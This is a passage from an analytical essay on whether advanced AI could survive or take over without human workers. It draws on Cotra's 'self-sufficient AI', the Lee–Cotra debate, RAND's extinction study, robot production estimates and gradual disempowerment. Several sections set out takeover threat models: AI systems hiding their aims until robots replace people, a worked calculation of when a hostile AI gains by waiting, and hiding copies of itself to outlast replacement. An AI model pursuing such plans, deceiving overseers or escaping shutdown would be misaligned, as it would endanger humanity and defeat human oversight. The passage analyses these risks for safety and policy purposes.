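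The most advanced chips need machines that project the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost $180 million to $380 million each, and that ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A fab that uses them costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

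Much of this work is already automated. People remain mainly to handle what the machines can't, and they often learn how to do that on the job.

| Part of the chain | Work that needs hands | Knowledge that is hard to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | Clearing blockages and repairing equipment, often in remote places | How a particular deposit or furnace behaves |
| Makers of chip-making machines | Assembling and aligning parts from thousands of suppliers | How to make the parts work together |
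| Chip factories | Repairing and adjusting machines, day and night | Which settings stop a given machine from causing a given fault |
| Power stations and the grid | Delivering fuel, replacing parts and mending lines after storms | The early signs that an old generator is about to fail |
| Data centres | Replacing failed chips, cables, pumps and fans | Which faults tend to occur together |
| Communications | Climbing poles and crawling under floors to connect cables | Where the cables really run, whatever the plans show |

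AI Impacts adds that each step in making advanced chips has only a few key companies, which are scattered around the world, and that much of their expertise exists only in people's heads. An AI that seized one country would therefore lack most of the supply chain.

Some of these needs are far more urgent than others. Without operators and fuel deliveries, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and an AI without electricity would stop almost at once. Chips last longer. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which run most AI systems, have a life of about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. If they fail at a steady rate, have an average life of six years and nobody replaces them, the share still working after $t$ years is $e^{-t/6}$. That is about 19 per cent after ten years and 4 per cent after twenty. Karnofsky's 300 million AI workers would shrink to 57 million and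 then to 11 million. An AI with a secure source of electricity and some way of doing repairs could thus keep running for a long time without new chips.

### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the point at which this objection would stop applying. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky adapted, now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

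Her definition requires growth as well as survival, and Cotra describes both in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter where the post first appeared. To survive, the AI systems would have to use robots to keep the power on and maintain the buildings. To grow, they could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials, and protection from solar storms and their own industrial pollution.

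Cotra's standard for self-sufficiency is high. An AI that kept itself running for thirty years on old chips and solar panels after humanity died out would not meet it. An AI could therefore outlive people for a while without being quite self-sufficient, but it would need self-sufficiency to replace them for good.

The definition also requires AI to be doing the work, not just able to do it. If an AI could run power stations through robots but people still ran them all, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this requirement useful because forecasters then have to consider how quickly companies will hand over the work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities, because chipmakers and AI companies would race to automate themselves. She also expects a confusing period in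 which people still do odd jobs throughout the chain and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of her post and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who compared AI's position with that of the wartime physicists, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10 or 20 per cent.

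Lee has reported on delivery robots and driverless cars, both of which spread much more slowly than their early success suggested. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI itself becomes much more intelligent. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee agrees that enough clever AI systems would probably find some way, but he thinks developing such a technology could take decades. Neither of them calculated a forecast, so the gap between their numbers mostly reflects a difference in judgment between two well-informed people.

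Tacit knowledge is one of the reasons they disagree. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings a certain machine needs. An AI that had read all the textbooks might be in much the same position.

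Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before then, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. She adds that an AI with enough general intelligence could do a new job badly at first, then improve by trial and error. Her second answer depends on how fast an AI can learn from physical experiments, which need time as well as intelligence. It also assumes that the AI can keep going while it does the job badly, as it could with a spare production line but not with the only power station.

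Cotra's first answer depends on what companies would gain. Lee asked whether fabs would run much faster without people, since otherwise automation would save only the wages. He suspected that most routine jobs in a fab are already automated and that people stay because somebody has to fix the machines, including at night. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can produce, so a firm that could build and run new fabs without waiting for scarce experts would make a great deal of money. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable, but he wondered whether the expertise in short supply was exactly the kind that nobody can write down.

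In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first advanced fab in Arizona, saying it couldn't find enough workers with the right skills, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The fab was producing advanced chips by early 2025. This suggests that tacit knowledge can move to a new place within a few years when experienced people go there to teach it. In Lee's thought experiment there are no experienced people left to teach it, and the same would be true if an AI killed them before learning what they knew.

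### How many people does AI need?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed without elaborating. Their agreement is some evidence for the estimate, since they disagree about so much else, but neither had counted. Cotra would like researchers to record what people and machines do at each step of sustaining these systems, and to track how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

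It would be hard to count the people AI depends on. The interviewer asked how anyone could separate the chips and power that support AI from the rest of the economy. A technician who repairs a chip factory needs food, a doctor and a bus to work, so the farmers, nurses and drivers who support her arguably belong in the total. But AI systems that no longer had to serve customers could abandon much of the economy and use fewer chips.

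Cotra asked Lee about an intermediate stage in which unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces carry out an AI's instructions, so the AI no longer needs specialists. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He rejected Cotra's suggestion that a thousand people might be enough and thought tens of millions was more likely.

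Cotra explained that she meant a thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagreed, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread around the world. If a robot at a mine in Chile does 99 per cent of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Suppose an AI economy needed 50,000 mines, ports, substations and factories, and each needed one person on call at all hours, which takes about five people working in shifts. The AI would need 250,000 workers, even if each of them did only a few minutes of useful work a day. To get down to a few thousand, it would have to close most of the sites or make the robots there almost perfectly reliable.

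Earpieces would change who could do the work more than how many workers were needed. A fab that depends on a few hundred irreplaceable engineers gives them a lot of power over its owner. If anyone with an earpiece could do their jobs, the owner could replace them as soon as they objected. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which language models failed to turn beginners into competent workers, suggests that AI can't yet do this for work as difficult as chipmaking. But an AI that gave much better instructions could weaken people's bargaining position long before robots took over the physical work.

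The number of workers AI needs also determines what kind of takeover is possible. An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs something like a functioning country, with shops, hospitals and a good deal of public consent. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of "coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough. A large company, a religious sect or a prison camp can contain a few thousand people. AI would still need human labour to survive, but that need would no longer protect the rest of humanity.

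### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked in 2025 whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They didn't ask whether an AI would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining three ways everyone might die.

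- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team thought that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Engineered disease.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. The team nevertheless considered extinction by this route plausible, with isolated communities as the main obstacle.
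- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places. Industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not.

The heating scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling it "a true extinction threat", although the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The team reported that it could neither establish a likely extinction risk from disease nor rule one out.

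Whatever the method, the RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to connect with the key physical systems that computers control;
3. a way to "survive and operate without human maintainers";
4. enough skill at persuasion and deception to get people to act for it and to keep its plans hidden.

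An AI trying to kill everyone would need to operate without maintainers because some people would survive the initial attack, especially in remote places, and it would have to go on finding and killing them. By then the workers who ran the power stations would be dead or in hiding, and the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down," according to the report. This would stop even an AI that didn't care about its own survival, because it could no longer kill the remaining survivors. AI Impacts' remark about suicide, by contrast, applies only to an AI that wants to keep running.

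The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that nothing would confine a superintelligence to the three methods that RAND chose. That is true, and a method that killed everyone at once would leave no survivors to pursue. But the objection relies again on the "finds a way" premise, and an AI that killed everyone would still have nobody to maintain and run the power stations.

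### Rule without replacement

The Existential Risk Observatory's better objection is that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over, since conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

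The example makes surrender to an AI look too easy because it leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI would need soldiers, police or robots to do the same. The example also makes later liberation look too likely. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, but nobody outside humanity could rescue people from an AI.

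RAND's team never claimed to have ruled out a takeover by AI that still needs people. Cotra thinks one is plausible, and writes that AI systems could keep "robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks." According to the online post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI could kill everyone, and itself, without having any robots. It could also rule over people without robots, by making them work for it. Only an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would need an independent industry.

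People whose work keeps an AI running would have some power over it, since they could stop working. A railway strike in the occupied Netherlands shows the value and limits of that power. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike at the request of their government in exile. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains they needed most, and stopped food shipments to the west of the country for several weeks. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. An AI without robots would have no replacement workers of its own, so a similar strike would hurt it more. But if the strikers shut down the power stations, people would also lose heating, water and most food deliveries, and a data centre with its own generators might last longer without grid power than a city could.

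People may also become more dependent on AI over time. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model of group decision-making. The researchers added AI systems to the groups and tracked how many humans and AIs were in the coalitions that could settle a decision. In the hypothetical end state, people have lost control and can't regain it unless the AIs choose to return it. Even if people had a chance to take it back, they might no longer have the skills. The model shows how such a change could become permanent, but it doesn't show that it will happen.

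A strike works only while people know how to run the system they want to take back. A country whose engineers had forgotten how to manage its power grid without AI would gain little by switching the AI off, even if the AI still needed people to repair the power lines.

### Could a few robots rebuild industry?

Some people think an AI could get rid of humanity without first having a working economy. One participant in an internet forum argument imagined that everybody dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as John von Neumann, with one chip, a solar panel and two robots. The robots build more robots from spare parts and scavenge chips and panels from empty houses and data centres. Each additional chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. The AI would take a long time to make its own chips, but it would not need to hurry, because solar panels can last thirty years and, the participant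 thought, well-treated GPUs could last for decades.

His opponent replied that robots and solar panels depend on long supply lines and would break down within weeks or months without them. Power grids, he said, would collapse within days. He thought an AI that destroyed the economy before automating it might need 300 to 3,000 years to recover, partly because people have already used up the most accessible resources.

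The first participant pointed out that his AI had its own solar panels and didn't need a grid. Home solar systems often switch themselves off during a power cut, but a competent electrician could get round that with car batteries and some wiring. His opponent admitted missing this detail and conceded that such an AI could rebuild industry "painfully and slowly".

The concession is sensible, but it relies on some generous assumptions. The AI has to be efficient enough to run on one chip, whereas today's leading models run on many. The robots have to be able to repair each other. Above all, each robot has to build, on average, more than one working replacement before it breaks. If 100 robots build 110 successors, and those build 121, the population grows until the spare parts run out, but if every 100 robots build only 90, it eventually dies out. If there are only two robots to start with,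 a single accident could end the population.

The hardest part would come when the AI had used up the old chips. The forum participant thought it could make new ones without copying today's industry, because that industry aims to make chips cheaply, not by the simplest method. Engineers can also draw a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons. This is far too slow for most commercial production, but the machines are much easier to build than ASML's, and an AI with plenty of time could fill enormous warehouses with them. That might remove the most difficult machine from the supply chain, but the AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and the other equipment in a fab.

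Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a plan in which a small set of machines on the Moon could grow into a complete industry within a few decades. This would take six generations of machines, beginning with the production of gases, crude metals and solar cells. Only the last generation would make all its own electronics. Until then, Earth would have to send whatever electronics the machines couldn't make, much as the AI on the forum would rely on scavenged chips. Nobody has tried the plan, so it shows only what some engineers consider possible.

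The forum story also assumes that everyone has died. RAND calculated that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave hundreds of thousands of survivors. They could smash solar panels. An AI might prepare for that by setting up a protected base beforehand. Another forum commenter thought the minimum would be a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. Such a base would be harder to hide than two robots, and the AI would have to get it built while people could still refuse to cooperate.

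### Cooperating or waiting

If AI and people need each other, they may have to get along. *The AI apocalypse myth*, an online post, calls the relationship symbiotic and argues that AI systems would be committing "mass suicide" if they exterminated humans. *The Silicon Leash* argues that neither side can safely turn on the other, because a superintelligence would need a functioning economy, and people would need help with the disruption that AI had caused.

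This is a good argument about what an AI would do while it depended on people, but it is much less informative about what the AI would do afterwards. Uber relied on human drivers while it spent years trying to develop cars that wouldn't need them. It gave up and sold that part of the business in 2020, so wanting independence doesn't guarantee getting it. But other companies kept working on the problem, and their driverless cars now carry some of Uber's passengers.

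In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which AI systems wait until they no longer need human labour before killing everyone. At first, AI systems run companies through human employees, who spend their days carrying out instructions. Later, two AI systems seize the internet and many robots, and win a war with the help of people who have sided with them. They keep the survivors entertained while they build a fleet of robots and an economy that doesn't need human labour. The survivors don't notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate. The AI systems kill them once the robots and the economy are in place.

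The story is an illustration, not a forecast, but it is consistent with all of the objection's claims about maintenance. In the story, the AI systems take over while they still need human workers, and that dependence only delays the killing. If the tacit-knowledge argument is right, an AI would have another reason to wait, since it could learn from the engineers for as long as it kept them at work.

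An AI might not have to build robot bodies in secret, because people might build and buy the robots themselves. Cotra expects companies to automate the supply chain because doing so is profitable. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of widely sold robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

Waiting is risky for the AI, however, because people might discover its aims or shut it down. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of success if it acts now, and an 80 per cent chance if it lasts ten years, until robots can replace people. If the risk of being discovered or shut down is 10 per cent a year, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting the ten years and a 28 per cent chance of success overall, so it should wait. If the risk is 30 per cent a year, its overall chance falls to about 2 per cent, and it would do better to act immediately, even though it still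 depends on people and would probably fail.

AI companies also replace their models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. A model that planned to wait ten years would have to hide a copy of itself, persuade its developer to keep it, or count on its successors to have the same aims. The reply that an AI could wait is therefore stronger for a long series of AI systems that share a goal than for any one of them.

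Cotra argues that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would try to make itself more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. If an AI secretly bought a power plant, this would be fairly easy to notice today, but much harder if every large AI company were buying power plants, robots and mines for ordinary commercial reasons.

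## How long the physical limit could last

An AI that wanted to replace human workers with robots would have to wait until somebody had built enough robot bodies to do the work of miners, electricians and technicians, and somebody had developed software that could control them well. The bodies and the software could arrive at very different times. If the bodies take longer, the wait depends on factories, gearboxes and ore. If the software takes longer, a more intelligent AI might shorten the wait by improving it, and robots that were nearly useless one year could become useful the next.

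### Bodies in 2026

Humanoid robots get the most attention because in principle they could take over human jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one count of 19,100 shipped worldwide, another of more than 22,000 from the research firm Counterpoint, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), bringing its nine-month total to about 38,000.

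Forecasts are much higher than these figures. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that Bank of America's researchers expected 90,000 shipments in 2026. To reach that number, companies would have to ship more robots in the last three months of the year than Counterpoint counted in the first nine.

Few of these robots do useful work. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, said in the same Reuters report that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to produce training data. Carmakers were testing them in single digits or tens. Most of the growth in 2026 came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. Shipments therefore measure how fast companies can build humanoids, but they are a poor measure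 of how much human labour the robots can replace.

Other robots are far more common than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and 5 million were in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms that repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place. Many could do more varied work with better software, so the number of robot bodies may be a smaller obstacle than it seems from the humanoid figures.

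### Passing the butter

Robot makers often divide control between a language model, which plans what to do next, and a second AI model, which turns each step into movements of the joints. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot without arms and were asked to deliver butter in an office. The job included finding the parcels by the door, working out which one held the butter, and waiting until someone had taken the butter. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance controlled the same robot through a web page.

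The people completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent. No model detected that the person it was looking for had moved, which the people detected every time. Claude Opus 4.1 got the top score for planning a long route, 60 per cent, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the models kept choosing destinations in a straight line, regardless of walls, and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner by accident. In other trials, a model drove the robot off some stairs while trying to photograph them as a warning.

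Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the scores no longer measure the best AI. But they still show that a model can be very good at mathematics and programming and bad at running an errand. A Google model with special training in physical reasoning scored 27 per cent, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A better planner might not help robots much yet. Sharrock and colleagues note that robot companies use much smaller language models than the best available, which suggests that the hard part of unloading a dishwasher is handling the dishes rather than planning the task.

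### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies are using the wrong data to teach robots to handle objects. Brooks has built robots for decades, and one of his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute.

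The companies Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train humanoid robots on videos of people doing chores. They expected robots to learn to use their hands from enormous amounts of data, as AI had learned to recognise speech, label images and write text. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, relies on methods that telephone engineers developed to compress voices while keeping them intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

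Brooks also thinks touch is too important to leave out. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory, a volunteer took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks expects it will be more than ten years before anyone makes a profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

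Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed 15 household tasks as a test, in three levels of difficulty. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. Relying only on cameras, its robots spread peanut butter and turned a key in a lock, which Holson had thought would require a sense of force. A camera on the wrist shows how far the rubber fingertips and the object bend, and the model can use that to estimate the force. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

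Brooks was therefore too pessimistic about what a robot could learn from vision, at least for single tasks. But Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts on average. People had also steered the robots through each task many times, and the company had trained its general model further on those recordings, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The result therefore doesn't show how a robot would do on a task it had never seen. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail, and that each step towards more general ability seems to take about ten times as much data.

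The general training mattered, however. A model trained on text and images but not on robot data completed none of the tasks, even with the same extra practice. If experience with many tasks reduces the practice needed to learn each new one, progress could speed up as companies collect more robot data.

Readers of Brooks's essay raised other objections. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she can't do everything a factory worker does, such as finding the right object in a bag by feel. That skill matters for AI's independence because repairs often require reaching behind a panel or into a cabinet. Another reader observed that language models had learned to write about the world without experiencing it, so robots might learn dexterity without touch, but admitted that the models had text from the internet to learn from and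 that no similar collection of data on hand movements exists.

Brooks mainly disputes the idea that a humanoid could do any human job without changes to the job. He expects plenty of robots in 15 years, with wheels, grippers, suction cups and extra arms. An AI in charge of a factory could rearrange the work to suit its machines. It could have parts delivered in fixed positions, or replace a whole broken unit instead of repairing it in place. Its biggest difficulty would be old power stations and grids designed for human hands.

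### From a demonstration to a working day

A robot that succeeds half the time can look impressive in a video, but it isn't reliable enough to run a power station. Suppose a robot repeats a one-minute task throughout an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, it fails about five times per shift. At 99.9 per cent, it runs for nearly 17 hours between failures on average, but a factory with a thousand such robots still averages one failure every minute. This may not matter if the robots can recognise and correct most of their own mistakes, but if each failure needs a person to fix it, the factory still depends on people.

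Driverless cars took a long time to become reliable. Holson says Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Brooks writes that making a technology work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

Those 15 years may overstate the delay for a superintelligence, which could find the causes of failure faster than Waymo's engineers did. But it would still need to observe robots failing in real workplaces, and rare failures take a long time to appear. Checking that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes tens of thousands of hours of operation. A thousand robots could provide that in a few days, so a company with a large fleet could improve its software much faster than one with a few prototypes.

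### Thirteen doublings

Suppose the software problem were solved and the world made 10,000 capable robots a year. Making 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles it makes now, would be a ten-thousandfold increase:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000}\right) \approx 13.3 \text{ doublings}$$

At one doubling a year, that takes about 13 years. At two a year, it takes less than seven.

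The starting point matters much less than the doubling time, which varies greatly between types of robot. If production started at 100,000 robots a year, ten times as many, it would need 3.3 fewer doublings. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated the doubling time from production between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
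|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid figure, because output is easy to double when it is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Growth at that rate would mean about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

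They also looked for parts that would run out, and found that the worst shortage would be in precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable gearbox now made went into humanoids, the world could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is about five doublings from the 2025 level. Gearbox makers can expand, since the work needs much less precision than chipmaking, but expanding takes time.

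Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western company can convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

When money was not a constraint during the Second World War, American fighter plane production went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling. Based on such cases and the supply of parts, Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for useful robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that people manage the expansion, and they don't account for robots building other robots.

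A doubling time measured at the start may not last. Suppose output doubles every six months for the first five doublings, then reaches the limit on gearboxes and doubles only every three years. Going from 10,000 to 100 million would take about 27 years. If the first five doublings instead take a year each and the rest take six months each, because robots have begun to build the factories, it would take about nine years. Someone who saw only the early figures would expect the first case to be faster.

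### Robots that build robots

Several researchers think the second pattern is more likely. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages of growth. AI first makes human workers much more productive by telling them what to do. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the last stage, machines work at the scale of molecules. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robot factories could double about once a year with existing physical technology, and that growth could then speed up as production methods improved with experience. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

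Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at about one doubling a year, using data on American industry. The data come from input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other goods each industry buys from the others. Binder uses them to calculate how much of each good industry must make to expand if robots and chips replace the workers. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the result holds even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

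A much simpler model shows what such estimates depend on:

$$r = a\,e^{-r\tau} - \delta, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{r}$$

- $a$ is the value of new machines, buildings and robots that each dollar's worth of existing ones produces in a year.
- $\tau$ is the number of years before new equipment starts to work, including the wait for permits and construction.
- $\delta$ is the share of equipment that wears out each year.
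- $r$ is the growth rate, and $T$ is the doubling time.

If $a$ is 0.8, $\delta$ is 0.1 and there is no delay, industry doubles in about a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but each of the common objections to fast growth amounts to a claim that one of them should be different.

| Change | Doubling time | Time for 13.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 13 years |
| Robots break more often, so 40 per cent of equipment wears out each year | 1.7 years | 23 years |
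| Permits and construction take two years | 2.2 years | 29 years |
| Poor ores and scarce energy halve what the equipment produces | 2.3 years | 31 years |
| Frequent breakdowns and halved output together | Never doubles | Never |

Each problem alone delays growth by 10 to 18 years, but two of them together stop it, because the industry then wears out as fast as it can replace itself. Considering the problems one at a time could therefore make an estimate much too optimistic.

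Ordinary materials seem unlikely to limit robot production much. At 60 kilograms each, 100 million robots would weigh 6 million tonnes, and the world makes nearly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. Rare earth metals for motor magnets could run short much sooner, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Forethought reports that Binder doesn't consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier. He may be right over several decades, but growth can still stall for years while manufacturers wait for a new mine.

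Powering the robots isn't a severe limit at this scale either. If 500 million robots each used half a kilowatt around the clock, they would need about 7 per cent of the world's current electricity output. Making and powering the chips that control them would take more electricity, and an industry that kept doubling would eventually need far more power than the world now generates.

Repair is a more serious problem, because machines wear out and fixing them is the kind of work robots do worst. In one breakdown of which jobs a self-expanding industry would need, installation, maintenance and repair make up about 6 per cent of all the work, while more than half of the work is either unnecessary in such an industry or needs no body. If robots could do everything except the hardest 3 per cent, the same number of people could support an industry about 33 times as large, so the remaining tasks would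 hardly slow growth at first. But AI would still depend on the people who did them, so an industrial explosion could be well under way before AI could survive without people.

The yearly doubling also assumes that industry puts almost all its output into expansion. People now consume most of what the economy produces, and a government that answered to voters would find it hard to stop them. Growth this fast is easier to imagine in a war, under a dictatorship, or after people have already lost control. While people still make the decisions, industry would probably double less than once a year, and AI would take longer to stop depending on them.

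Cheaper robots would raise $a$. Brooks doubts that they will become cheap in the way chips did, because a machine that lifts real loads can't keep shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as allowing that the price might fall to a quarter of what it is now. Chinese companies already sell four-legged robots for over 90 per cent less than Boston Dynamics, the American pioneer, but those include small models that carry very little.

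### When people hand over the controls

An AI wouldn't have to seize robots if the robots' owners gave it control of them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control this way without any AI planning it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to worry about strikes. A state that gets its revenue from automated companies, and its security from automated weapons, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, because a company or army that refuses could lose to one that doesn't.

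Ajeya Cotra has described a similar world, in which companies can't compete and armies can't win unless they defer to AI. People could still own the factories and hold formal authority. But if they tried to take back control, they would have to do it without the industry and defences they relied on.

This changes the "finds a way" premise, because the AI doesn't need a brilliant plan for getting a body. People supply the body for ordinary commercial and military reasons. The AI also needs much less intelligence than the argument from human dominance requires, so even Butterick's stupid but dominant machine could gain control this way.

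So far the evidence for such a handover is stronger for software than for robots. Companies already let AI agents spend money and hire people, but factories are still testing humanoid robots. Armies have more suitable bodies available in drones. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, and the war in Ukraine increased production of small attack drones, which began in workshops instead of large factories, to more than 2 million a year. People still steer most of these drones, but enemies can jam the radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

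The main objection is that using AI to run something doesn't mean giving up the power to stop it. Airlines have used autopilots for decades, and pilots can still switch them off. Owners also don't want to lose their property to their own machines, so they have good reason to keep manual controls and to buy from more than one supplier. Keeping manual control works well with autopilots because pilots practise flying without them and mistakes are usually obvious. It would work less well for a whole economy, because manual backups cost money every year and seem wasteful if nobody uses them, so competition tends to eliminate them.

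Mistakes by AI systems might warn people in time. An AI that damages a factory in a trial gives its owner a reason to slow down. But a hostile AI that was waiting to act would work well until then, so a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for an autopilot, which has no plans.

### Keeping AI dependent on people

If AI's need for human workers gives people some protection, governments could try to preserve it. They could limit the number of general-purpose robots, forbid remote control and remote software updates, or require human workers at power stations, chip factories and other critical sites.

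A limit on robots would be easier to enforce than a limit on software, because robots need factories and large numbers of precision gearboxes. The five largest makers of humanoids accounted for 85 per cent of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家. But TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. A production limit that applied only in the United States or Europe would affect almost none of this production.

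It would also be hard to define a general-purpose robot. If the rule defined it by its legs or human shape, companies could switch to wheels, as Brooks expects them to do anyway. If the rule covered any machine able to do many kinds of work, better software could suddenly bring millions of existing factory arms under it. Limiting remote updates would partly solve this, but owners would lose a quick way to fix faults, including dangerous ones.

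If 100 million robots each did work worth $20,000 a year, giving them up would cost $2 trillion a year. People would keep doing dangerous jobs in mines and on power lines, and countries with ageing populations would have too few carers.

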